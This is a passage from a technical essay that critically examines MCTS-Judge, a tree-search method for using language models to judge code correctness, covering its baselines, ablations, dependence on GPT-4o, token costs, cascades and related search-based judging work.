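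BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, so its margin of error is less than three points, and all five gains there, from about 7 to 29 points, are well outside it. These gains have the strongest statistical support, but they come partly from a different reward. On some BigCodeBench tasks, Wang and colleagues used "simulated discussions" instead of simulated execution, and they don't say on how many.

### A weak starting point

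Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 41% is a low baseline. Accuracy below half on a yes-or-no question often means that the judge leans heavily towards one answer. In Tong and Zhang's results, for example, GPT-3.5 was right about only 41.67% of BigCodeBench programs when asked directly without a reference solution, yet its verdicts correlated positively with the truth (0.131). Both can be true only if the judge approved most of the programs although most were wrong, or rejected most although most were right.

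DeepSeek may have had the same problem on APPS. Generated programs often fail competition tasks. Tong and Zhang cite a success rate of 0.92% on APPS for Codex, an older code model. If most of the 100 programs were wrong and DeepSeek approved too many of them, part of the gain came from rejecting programs more readily. Requiring code to pass all three simulated tests would encourage that. Wang and colleagues report neither how many of the programs were wrong nor separate error rates for right and wrong programs. These figures matter for interpreting the 80% accuracy, because a judge that rejected every program would have an accuracy equal to the share of wrong programs.

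CodeJudge is a better baseline. With its two calls, DeepSeek reached 62% on APPS, so everything else in MCTS-Judge added 18 points. Over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, MCTS-Judge was on average 9.2 points more accurate than CodeJudge and 6.8 points more accurate than the best of the three simple prompts for each combination. The second comparison slightly favours the simple prompts, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. MCTS-Judge was still more accurate in every combination, though by less than a point for Qwen on BigCodeBench.

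Wang and colleagues did not include an intermediate baseline, a single prompt that lets the model reason step by step before it answers. Tong and Zhang tried this with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval-X. It was right 77.65% of the time, four points below CodeJudge in the same comparison. Sometimes the model gave its verdict in the first sentence and then made up evidence for it, and other times it repaired the code and judged the repaired version. So CodeJudge's two-call format has some value, at least for a model of that generation, and MCTS-Judge inherits that benefit.

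### Taking the system apart

To find out which components matter, Wang and colleagues ran partial versions of MCTS-Judge with DeepSeek on the 100 APPS tasks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41% |
| Every check once, then a majority vote | 54% |
| Search, with rewards from majority voting | 65% |
| Search, with rewards from the model's review of its own reasoning | 65% |
| Search, with rewards from simulated execution | 78% |
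| The same, with self-assessment in choosing branches | 80% |

The increase from 41% to 54% comes from adding several written checks, without any search. This changes two things at once, because the model can now write an analysis before it answers, and it answers several questions instead of one. Comparison with CodeJudge, which writes a single analysis, helps to separate the two effects. CodeJudge reached 62%, eight points more than the vote over all the checks. Noise could explain a gap of that size on 100 programs, but the result gives no sign that the additional checks helped or that more perspectives make a better judge.

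What the checks cover may be part of the reason. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, gives boundary conditions, exception handling and compliance with the specification as examples. Tong and Zhang inspected 600 wrong verdicts from CodeJudge and attributed 20.75% of them to complaints about error handling, which the task often did not require. With a separate check on exceptions, that complaint would count as a separate vote in the verdict.

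The two versions at 65% come closest to testing the search alone, because the base model produces the reward without outside help. They gained 11 points over the single vote. But they ran many more checks, and no version in the table uses the same number of calls for repeated votes without a tree. The 11 points may therefore come from repetition as much as from how UCT directs it. These versions were also only three points more accurate than CodeJudge, which needs two calls.

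The cleanest comparison is between the versions that scored 65% and 78%, which differ only in their reward. A net gain of 13 programs out of 100 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 35. They probably disagreed on fewer than that, since they share a base model, a set of checks and a search procedure. Simulated execution is therefore a much better reward than the model's own votes or self-criticism.

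Tong and Zhang's inspection of CodeJudge's errors suggests why. They found that 52.83% came from misreading what the code does and 26.42% from misreading what the task requires. Tracing the code on a specific input addresses the first fault, and GPT-4o's expected outputs give the base model some protection against the second. The tests should also counter needless complaints about error handling, because a missing safeguard doesn't matter if every output is right.

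Adding self-assessment then raises the number of programs judged correctly by two, which is too few to show that it works. Self-assessment has a weight of only 0.1, and the final verdict is itself a random draw, so two runs of the same version could easily differ by that much. Wang and colleagues don't report the variation between runs. Tong and Zhang ran the open models three times each. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the correlation between CodeJudge's verdicts and the truth on APPS was 0.161, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

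All of these versions use the model and benchmark with the largest gain. Wang and colleagues also tried different settings on APPS with this model and do not mention using separate tasks to choose among them. Other models may gain much less from the same components, since Llama-3.1-8B gained only six points on APPS from the complete system.

### How much of the gain comes from GPT-4o

GPT-4o writes and validates the test cases for every base model, so the 80% result doesn't come from a 16-billion-parameter model alone. A user who can call GPT-4o for the tests could also ask it for the verdict. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate GPT-4o is when asked directly or with CodeJudge's prompts. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that giving GPT-4o's tests to a smaller model is better than using GPT-4o as the judge.

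The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o's role. In the description of the method, the base model does the line-by-line tracing. But when discussing limitations, Wang and colleagues write that the reward mechanism uses GPT-4o and that open models often struggle with accurate line-by-line execution. They may mean only that GPT-4o writes the tests. If GPT-4o also did some of the tracing for the open models, the comparison between rewards would partly compare DeepSeek with GPT-4o.

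The GPT-4o control partly addresses this concern. Using test cases alone, it was only 55% accurate on APPS, which shows that combining GPT-4o with tests does not guarantee an accurate judge.

This control differs from simulated execution in MCTS-Judge not only in lacking the tree but also in its model and its tests. In MCTS-Judge, GPT-4o writes the tests from the problem statement and never sees the code. In the control, GPT-4o sees the complete program and a public example, and writes inputs and expected outputs for a function inside that program. If the code is faulty, the expected outputs GPT-4o works out from it may contain the same fault, and the code would then pass. The control could therefore be much less accurate than the reward in MCTS-Judge, even with a stronger model tracing the code.

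The experiments lack a control that measures the accuracy of simulated execution alone, with DeepSeek as the tracer. MCTS-Judge already simulates execution whenever it assigns a reward, so Wang and colleagues would only have to compare those results with the known answers. If simulated execution alone were right about 80% of the time, the checks and the tree would add nothing to accuracy on these tasks. If it were right 65% of the time, combining it with the checks would add about 15 percentage points. Even then, a simpler combination, such as counting the simulated result as several extra votes, might do as well as the search.

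### Results without a reference solution

The judges in all the results so far had a reference solution. Anyone with a correct program can often test a new one by running both on many inputs and comparing the outputs. A judge is most useful when no correct program exists, and Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments without giving the judges a reference solution. The table shows the results on APPS in per cent.

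| Base model | Direct answer, no reference | CodeJudge, no reference | MCTS-Judge, no reference | MCTS-Judge, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 49 | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61 | 62 | 74 | 79 |
| Codestral-22B | 43 | 48 | 74 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 47 | 62 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 70 | 72 | 76 |

Without a correct solution to refer to, DeepSeek gains 22 points from the search instead of 39. Its accuracy with the search falls from 80% to 71%, while its accuracy when answering directly rises from 41% to 49%. A correct solution ought to make judging easier, but QwQ-32B also did better without one, rising from 60% to 69%. Swings this large suggest that a single score on 100 programs is weak evidence. They also fit the suspicion that the 41% came from a bias towards one answer, which a small change in the prompt can shift.

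Across the three benchmarks, the mean gain over direct answers is about 15.6 points without a reference solution, slightly more than with one. Without the reference, MCTS-Judge lost 4.6 points on average and CodeJudge lost 8.7. MCTS-Judge probably lost less because the judge can learn from GPT-4o's tests much of what a reference solution would show about what the program should do.

Without a reference, DeepSeek's score on BigCodeBench dropped by 11 points to 51.58%, which is hardly usable, and Codestral's dropped by 16 points. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, but their example is Llama-3.1-8B, whose APPS score didn't change. MCTS-Judge also loses its APPS lead over o1-mini, which stayed at 78% without a reference while the best version of MCTS-Judge reached 74%. The no-reference results do not include o1-preview.

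How much a reference helps also depends on the judge. *ICE-Score* (2023) found no significant improvement from adding reference code in its original tests on easier programs. Tong and Zhang found a clear benefit on the harder benchmarks. With GPT-3.5, for example, CodeJudge correctly judged 74.56% of BigCodeBench programs with a reference and 54.56% without one.

### GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning

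Wang and colleagues also claim that MCTS-Judge reasons better than the o1 models and QwQ-32B. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of written analyses and pick the better one for thoroughness, logic, depth of analysis and overall quality. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that MCTS-Judge won.

| Opponent | Base model of MCTS-Judge | Thoroughness | Logic | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
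| o1-preview | DeepSeek | 64.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| o1-preview | Qwen | 71.2 | 50.8 | 65.2 | 47.7 |
| o1-mini | DeepSeek | 74.2 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 53.8 |
| o1-mini | Qwen | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek | 72.0 | 74.2 | 61.4 | 50.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen | 68.9 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 56.1 |

MCTS-Judge won easily on thoroughness, as expected of a method that works through a long list of checks and writes up each one. The overall ratings do not support the abstract's claim of superior overall quality. Against o1-preview, MCTS-Judge lost slightly more often than it won with both base models. The percentages are consistent with 132 comparisons per row, which gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so all six overall results are consistent with an even split between wins and losses.

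GPT-4o is also an LLM judge and has the usual weaknesses of one. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as judges of coding tasks and found all of them sensitive to irrelevant changes such as the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders, or what text it received from the o1 models, whose full reasoning OpenAI did not show to users. If GPT-4o compared MCTS-Judge's complete set of checks with a short summary of o1's reasoning, MCTS-Judge would seem more thorough regardless of which model judged better.

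These ratings also don't measure whether a verdict is correct. In the `same_chars` example, some analyses described the fault but still ended in a vote for the code. Developers may find such analyses useful even when the verdict is wrong, but testing this would require developers to evaluate them.

### Replications and tests on newer models

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of these experiments. Wang and colleagues promise to release the code and the pipeline for generating tests once a venue accepts the paper. Tong and Zhang, by contrast, released both code and data for CodeJudge. Someone could build an approximate copy of MCTS-Judge from the printed prompts and settings, but its results might differ because the paper omits the prompts for the other checks and doesn't clearly explain the rule for the final draw.

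*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes MCTS-Judge, the system by Wang and colleagues, but does not test it again. The only sign of a later comparison is the *code correctness evaluation* page on Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results. On BigCodeBench and the five HumanEval-X languages, it lists F1 scores of 66.3 to 72.9 for a newer method called CoCoA and only 30.0 to 46.4 for MCTS-Judge. F1 combines the share of approved programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that the judge approves. The MCTS-Judge scores do not come from the original paper, so somebody has probably run the system as a baseline.

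Those scores look bad for MCTS-Judge, but the listing doesn't give the base model, the settings or the share of correct programs, which strongly affects F1. If half the programs were correct, a judge that approved everything would get an F1 of 66.7, about as high as some of CoCoA's scores. The listing has too little detail to count as an independent test, but it is a reason to look for one.

There are also no published results for the search on a model released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence concerns other elaborate judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which divide the judging among several agents, along with three recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the newer models nor the multi-agent methods consistently agreed with human raters more than the older judges from the original studies did.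 The judges rated code summaries, commit messages and the readability of code, where people often disagree about the right score. Simulated execution has no obvious use in these tasks, so the result casts some doubt on elaborate judging in general but doesn't show whether MCTS-Judge would help a current model find faults in a program.

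## What a searched verdict costs

In the abstract of the MCTS-Judge paper, Wang and colleagues claim that the system surpasses the o1 models with "3× fewer tokens". (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Their evidence is the average number of tokens each judge generated per program on APPS. With DeepSeek as the base model, they report 2,065 reasoning tokens plus 412 "for simulation in parallelization", for a total of 2,477.

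| Judge | Tokens per program | Ratio to 2,065 | Ratio to 2,477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 5,631 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| o1-mini | 3,755 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,559 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

o1-preview generated somewhat less than three times as many tokens as MCTS-Judge, and o1-mini far less than three times as many. The paper's conclusion also applies the "one-third of the tokens" claim to QwQ-32B, which generated about as many tokens as MCTS-Judge. The comparison leaves out the direct answer and CodeJudge, the rivals that use the fewest tokens.

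### Counting the calls

The published settings allow a separate estimate. Let R be the number of rollouts, D the depth of the tree, T the number of tests simulated per rollout and K the number of repetitions of each test. Each check and each simulated run takes two calls. If the system reuses nothing, the number of calls to the base model is at most

calls = R · (2D + 2TK) = 8 · (18 + 42) = 480

That is 72 checks and 168 simulated runs for one verdict. The global evaluation and the self-assessments add perhaps ten short calls.

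Reusing results can lower the total only slightly. A node in the tree can store the result of its check so that later rollouts passing through it don't repeat the work, but most steps of a rollout lie beyond the stored part of the tree. With an even split between branches, and allowing for null actions, about 60 of the 72 checks would still have to run.

Full reuse would save far more. If a check gives the same answer wherever it comes in a path, as the printed prompt suggests, the system needs to run each of the nine checks only once. If one set of simulated runs serves the whole search, the system needs 21 simulated runs.

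| | No reuse | Results stored in the tree | Full reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 72 | about 60 | 9 |
| Simulated runs | 168 | 168 | 21 |
| Calls | 480 | about 456 | 60 |

With full reuse, the tree itself would cost almost nothing.

### What 2,065 tokens can cover

Wang and colleagues don't state whether their count covers the whole search or only the trajectory that supplied the verdict. The arithmetic suggests that it covers only that trajectory, but we can't confirm this until they release the code.

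If 2,065 tokens were spread over 72 checks, each check would get about 29 tokens, or roughly 20 words. The eight analyses in the `same_chars` example average about 42 words for a function only two lines long, and competition programs need more explanation. With nine checks, each would get about 229 tokens, which is a plausible length for a paragraph of analysis.

The 412 tokens for simulation are even harder to reconcile with a full count. They would allow fewer than three tokens for each of 168 runs, or about 20 for each of 21 runs, and 20 tokens are too few to trace a competition program line by line. They could cover one run, or one run of each of the three tests at about 137 tokens each. The phrase "in parallelization" may mean that simultaneous runs count only once.

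If these readings are right, the whole search generates many more tokens than the paper's comparison suggests. The table below multiplies the inferred lengths by the number of checks and runs, ignoring the short yes-or-no answers and the comparisons of outputs.

| Length of one simulated run | No reuse | Full reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 412 tokens | 85,700 | 10,700 |
| 137 tokens | 39,600 | 4,900 |

Without reuse, the search would generate 7 to 15 times as many tokens as o1-preview. With full reuse, it would generate anywhere from slightly fewer to about twice as many. The claimed threefold saving doesn't hold in any of the four cases.

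The compute behind a verdict is better measured over the whole search, since the discarded trajectories use as much compute as the chosen one. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares two versions of MCTS on competition mathematics and counts tokens this way, including those in branches that the final output did not use.

Comparing token counts also puts MCTS-Judge at a disadvantage, because a small model needs less computation per token. Wang and colleagues put o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion, figures they took from a paper on detecting medical errors. If those sizes are right and computation grows in proportion to size, even 85,700 tokens from a 16-billion-parameter model would take about a fifth less computation than o1-preview's 5,631 tokens, though still more than three times as much as o1-mini's. This comparison covers only the text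 that the models write.

### Costs outside the count

Judges also use input tokens, which far outnumber output tokens when the verdict is short. *RTLC -- Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (2026) logged a judge's token use on a benchmark of answer pairs and found that a plain verdict took 245 input tokens and 5 output tokens. In MCTS-Judge, the prompt for every analysis and every simulated run must include the program. If those prompts average 1,000 tokens, a search without reuse takes 240,000 input tokens for one verdict. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and some discount repeated text, so the bill would grow more slowly than the token count.

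GPT-4o makes 27 additional calls: one to write five test cases, one to put them into a standard format, and 25 to check each case five times. At 200 tokens per call, that is 5,400 output tokens, nearly as many as o1-preview generated for its whole verdict. The tests depend only on the problem, so someone judging 50 programs for the same problem needs these 27 calls only once, but judging 50 programs for different problems takes 50 times as many.

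Waiting time is a separate problem. The RTLC procedure has the model analyze the same item ten times and then critique the analyses. The ten analyses don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and the whole procedure takes about 13 seconds, against 1.2 for a plain verdict. MCTS can't run its rollouts in parallel as easily, because each rollout's path depends on the rewards of earlier ones. If each check also has to wait for the previous one, as the notation in the MCTS-Judge paper implies, the checks alone require 144 calls in sequence, which would take almost two and a half minutes at one second per call. If the checks are independent, running them in parallel would cut the sequence to about 16 calls.

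Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, but do not report running times. Generating fewer tokens does not necessarily make a search faster. In the mathematics experiments of *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, a modified search generated 22% fewer tokens than ordinary MCTS with one model and 42% fewer with another, but took about as long, partly because guiding it required extra computation.

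### Does accuracy keep rising?

Using DeepSeek and Qwen as base models on APPS, Wang and colleagues varied the number of tests, the repetitions per test, the depth of the tree and the number of rollouts. They report that accuracy improves with more computation, though the trends differ between settings and models. They plot the results as curves and call the pattern a "test-time scaling law".

The term "scaling law" overstates what the experiment shows. In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula, fitted to results at several sizes, that predicts performance at a size nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues fit no formula and test no prediction. Their curves also come from only 100 programs, so a rise of a few points from one setting to the next could be noise. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that a larger budget helped these two models on this benchmark.

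Higher settings are also not always better. Extra repetitions don't help when the judge makes the same tracing error each time, and extra depth helps only if there are more useful checks to run. Because a program must pass every test, adding tests makes the search more likely to expose a fault but also more likely to reject a correct program.

Suppose simulating a correct program gives the right result on each test 95% of the time, and each test has a 30% chance of exposing the fault in a faulty program. If half the programs are correct and we ignore tracing errors on faulty ones, simulated execution performs as follows.

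| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 66% | 76% |
| 5 | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% | 79% |

Going from three to five tests raises accuracy by about four points. Going from five to ten doubles the computation needed for simulation and lowers accuracy slightly. With more accurate tracing, accuracy would peak at a higher number of tests. A user would therefore need labelled programs of the relevant kind to choose the number of tests, and couldn't assume that more computation improves accuracy.

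### Spending more only on hard cases

Wang and colleagues run the full search on every program. A cascade instead runs a cheap judge on every item and an expensive judge only on the uncertain ones. Its average cost per verdict is the cost of the cheap judge plus the share of items escalated times the cost of the expensive judge. The saving depends on how many items can safely be left to the cheap judge.

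*JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this in September 2026 with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, against about $12 for GPT-6, the stronger judge. When JEV's confidence, the probability of its most likely verdict, falls below a threshold, GPT-6 judges the item from scratch and its verdict replaces JEV's. The table shows results on pairs of answers that were not used to set the threshold, with accuracy in per cent.

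| Pairs | JEV | Cascade | GPT-6 | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code) | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets, run live | 76.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 74% | 76% |

On JudgeBench the cascade kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy and saved a third of its fee. The live test is the most useful guide to hard material because the researchers fixed the whole procedure in advance and chose two sets on which JEV was weak. The cascade matched GPT-6 exactly but escalated three-quarters of the pairs. The median wait hardly changed, at 1.87 seconds against 1.91.

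JEV, the low-compute judge, is poorly suited to code. JEV and GPT-6 were both nearly perfect on pairs where a bug was visible in the text, but JEV trailed by 17 to 21 points when the judge had to trace the program. A cascade for code would therefore escalate a large share of programs, which is safe but takes more compute.

A weaker first judge can eliminate the saving. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a cascade whose first judge is close to random guessing escalates 90–100% of items. For this reason, DeepSeek's direct answers on APPS, which are 41% accurate, would be a bad first stage for MCTS-Judge.

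Even a good cascade can't fix the cheap judge's confident errors, because it doesn't send those items to the expensive judge. It also gains nothing where both judges make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on individual rubric criteria. On JEV's most confident errors, the other models gave the same answer 96% of the time, against the 50% expected if errors were independent. With these models as the second stage, a JEV cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen after the results were known. This supports using cascades to save money rather than to gain accuracy. Most of the criteria concern qualities of essays and conversations, though, so the overlap may be different for code, especially if the second judge traces the program.

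Choosing the threshold also takes some labelled data. In simulations with JEV and GPT-6, the cheapest threshold that stayed within two points of GPT-6 on the labelled sample lost more than two points on new items in 40–50% of trials. A more cautious rule, which allowed for the small sample, cut that rate to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

Some methods check for disagreement instead of low confidence. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The verdict stood if it was the same both times. Otherwise, the judge wrote evaluation instructions for that pair, judged it again, and used feedback on its own reasoning to improve the instructions for later pairs.

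With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the selective version cost 3.9 times as much as a single plain verdict, while applying the full method to every pair cost 10.9 times as much. On two benchmarks of answers about images, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 53% to 65% and from 75% to 81%. The selective version matched or beat the full one on this measure. Its accuracy in a single order was seven points lower than the full version's on one benchmark and four points higher on the other.

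The saving depended heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs, the cost rose to 15.2 times that of a plain verdict. Jwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their test misses cases where the judge is consistently wrong.

MCTS-Judge evaluates one program at a time, so there is no order to swap. Disagreement between repeated direct verdicts, or between a direct verdict and CodeJudge's, might be a comparable signal. Repetition alone would rarely trigger a search if the judge were as consistent as LLaMA-3-8B was in Tiwari's experiment.

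### A budget for 1,000 verdicts

The following budget compares running the search on all 1,000 programs with running it on a fifth of them. It assumes that every program solves a different problem, each check produces 229 tokens, each simulated run produces 412, and every prompt containing a program is 1,000 tokens long. In the selective version, a two-call judge like CodeJudge first writes one 229-token analysis of every program.

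| | All, no reuse | A fifth, no reuse | All, full reuse | A fifth, full reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model calls | 480,000 | 98,000 | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| Input tokens | 240 million | 49 million | 30 million | 7 million |
| Output tokens | 86 million | 17 million | 11 million | 2.4 million |
| GPT-4o calls | 27,000 | 5,400 | 27,000 | 5,400 |

For the same 1,000 programs, o1-preview would generate 5.6 million output tokens. Reusing results saves more than running the search on only a fifth of the programs would, and nobody has to identify the hard ones. The savings multiply when both methods are used together.

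In the live test of *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 cost $16.60 per 1,000 pairs. Searching on every program with no reuse would match that price only if the base model cost no more than about 5 cents per million tokens, input and output combined, and GPT-4o's work were free. With full reuse, the limit rises to about 41 cents. GPT-6 might cost more on long competition programs, but it is worth pricing a single verdict from a strong current model before building a search around a weak one.

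Accuracy depends on which fifth of the programs gets the search. DeepSeek was right about 62% of APPS programs with CodeJudge and 80% with MCTS-Judge. Choosing 200 of the 1,000 programs at random would raise accuracy from 62% to about 66%. If a perfect signal chose only programs that CodeJudge had got wrong, and the search was right on 80% of those, accuracy would reach 78%. Even then, 180 of CodeJudge's 380 errors would never reach the search. The search would probably also do worse on such hard cases, and no real signal is perfect. A fifth is a more sensible share for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval-X, where CodeJudge was wrong on only about 14% of programs, though the full search added less than two percentage points there.

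## Search used beforehand: scoring rules, training data and test cases

MCTS-Judge starts a new search for every program and discards the tree after the verdict. A developer can instead search once, keep the product, such as a list of marking criteria or a set of training examples, and use it with a judge that needs only one call per item. If the search costs S and its product serves n verdicts, then

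cost per verdict = S/n + v

where v is the cost of the single call. A search of 6,000 calls costs about as much as 12 or 13 MCTS-Judge verdicts without reuse of results. Spread over 100,000 verdicts, it adds 0.06 calls to each.

Searching beforehand also makes it easier to find a good reward. Wang and colleagues had to construct theirs from simulated execution, but a developer who searches in advance can choose items with known answers, such as essays that teachers have already marked or mathematics problems with an answer key. However, what the search produces may work better on those items than on the ones the judge scores later.

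### Scoring rules learned from human marks

A judge without fixed criteria may invent different ones each time. In *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, Meng and Mao (2025) had Qwen-7B propose criteria for marking essays and then apply them. The criteria varied widely across 600 responses. To address this, they search for a set of criteria that reproduces human marks.

Each node of the search tree is a set of criteria. A criterion consists of an aspect, such as organisation or word choice, and a rubric that describes what earns each score. The root is the empty set. At first, each branch adds a criterion from a pool that a large language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, can write in advance. Once a set reaches its maximum size (six for essays), each branch instead makes one criterion's rubric stricter or more lenient. The exploration constant is higher in the first stage, so the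 search tries many combinations before it refines a few.

To compute the reward, DeepSeek-V2.5 scores 200 human-labelled samples on one criterion at a time. The system averages each sample's scores, and the reward is the agreement between these averages and the human labels. For essays, the system measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. This measure penalises a three-point error nine times as heavily as a one-point error.

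The system stores these scores, so adding a criterion to a set takes only 200 new calls. Meng and Mao acknowledge that the method still takes a lot of computation overall, because a language model has to predict the scores used to calculate every reward. For essays, the pool holds up to ten aspects. If each has three versions (original, stricter and more lenient), scoring all 30 versions on 200 essays takes 6,000 calls.

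These shortcuts leave little need for the tree search. Once the 6,000 scores exist, every set's prediction is a simple average of stored numbers, so an ordinary computer could check all 235,011 possible sets of up to six criteria without calling the model again. The tree search can save calls by never trying some of the 30 criteria, but Meng and Mao don't compare it with a simpler way of choosing criteria.

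After the search, they keep the five sets with the highest average reward and insert a randomly chosen one into each judging prompt, a method they call Chain-of-Rule. The table compares it with asking for a score directly and with asking the judge to write its own criteria first. For product reviews, the figure is the average error in stars, so lower is better.

| Task and measure | Judge | Direct score | Own criteria | Learned rules |
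|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (kappa) | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.298 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.163 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.286 | 0.122 | 0.316 |
| Summaries (correlation) | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.009 | 0.493 | 0.586 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.600 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.456 |
| Product reviews (error) | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.182 | 0.312 | 0.209 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.212 | 1.119 | 1.123 |
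| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

Learned rules gave the best result for every judge on essays and summaries. But the large gains on essays were mostly for DeepSeek, the model whose scores guided the search. For the two Qwen models, the rules improved on the better of the two plain prompts by only about 0.03. Even the highest kappa in the table, 0.316, indicates weak agreement with human markers.

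On product reviews, the rules helped DeepSeek but not the Qwen models, whose ratings were still off by more than a star on average. Meng and Mao suggest that short reviews need little reasoning. The learned rules for this task also cover only two aspects, positive sentiment and level of satisfaction, which add little information beyond the task itself.

For essays, the search selected five of the six aspects in the human marking guidelines and none from outside them. Meng and Mao calculate that a random choice from the pool would match this well only 2.4% of the time. But the prompt they used to generate the pool named all six aspects, so the search only selected them over the other four and didn't discover them.

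Meng and Mao also trained a judge, RuAE, to use the rules. They trained it from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. The judge scored two texts at a time, and the reward was higher when its scores were close to the human scores and put the texts in the right order. RuAE reached a kappa of 0.379 on essays, the best of any model they tested, and cut the error on product reviews to 0.37 stars. On summaries it barely improved on the rules alone, with a correlation of 0.466.

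Some of this success may come from training on labelled examples rather than from the rules. The essay training split alone has 2,382 examples, and no version was trained the same way without the rules. The other comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, scored 0.017 on essays, far below the model's 0.286 before fine-tuning. Something seems to have gone wrong in that training, so beating it is weak evidence that the rules help.

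### Solutions as practice material for judges

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses search to produce training examples for multimodal judges, which read images as well as text. Its system, Judge-MCTS, builds a tree of solutions to problems that include an image. Each node is one step of reasoning, such as identifying an object or applying a formula.

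Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, writes the steps. The reward estimates whether a path of reasoning is correct. A stronger model, Seed1.6-VL, acts as a judge to guide the choice of rollouts. Chen and colleagues don't explain exactly how these two signals combine.

Judge-MCTS keeps the incorrect solutions that a search for the best answer would discard, because a judge needs to train on both good and bad solutions. It sorts solutions by correctness and by length, short or long. Each training pair has one correct and one incorrect solution, and the pairs cover all four combinations of length. A model that always prefers the longer or the shorter solution can't do well on these pairs.

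In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on about 142,000 pairs from public datasets, as a control, and another on the same pairs plus 13,000 from the search. They made a third version by applying reinforcement learning to the control, using the 13,000 searched pairs and 16,000 public ones. They tested all versions on M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs that they built, and on two existing benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

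| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | M-JudgeBench | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.78 | 63.91 | 65.74 |
| Public pairs | 53.48 | 77.15 | 65.41 |
| Public and searched pairs | 57.46 | 76.82 | 65.67 |
| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning | 62.42 | 80.75 | 65.52 |

The searched pairs added four points on M-JudgeBench and made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. The results were similar for five other base models. Across all six, the average gain was 6.8 points on M-JudgeBench, 0.7 on VL-RewardBench and less than 0.1 on Multimodal RewardBench.

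Reinforcement learning produced the best scores, including a gain of 3.6 points on VL-RewardBench over training on public pairs alone. Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without the searched pairs, so the improvement could come from the training method, the data or both.

Most of the four-point gain comes from one unusual kind of question. The next table shows the net increase in the number of pairs Qwen3-VL-8B judged correctly after training that included the searched pairs, calculated from the published percentages.

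| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correct answer against long wrong solution | 960 | +106 |
| Short correct solution against long wrong one | 325 | −21 |
| Long correct solution against short wrong one | 325 | +45 |
| Solutions of similar length, one wrong | 1,364 | +31 |
| Same correct answer, one with a flawed step | 738 | −13 |
| All | 3,712 | +148 |

In the 960 pairs of the first kind, the right choice is a single line such as "Final Answer: 6", and the wrong one is a detailed argument by a strong model. Chen and colleagues used questions that none of their models had solved correctly, and the judge had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to have solved many of these problems that way, so it may simply have become more willing to choose a bare answer.

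Accuracy on these pairs rose from 4% to 15%, and to 36% with reinforcement learning, which is still worse than tossing a coin. According to the paper's detailed results, they account for 301 of the 351 extra correct verdicts that reinforcement learning brought. (Those results give a total accuracy of 62.93%, slightly different from the 62.42% in the main table.)

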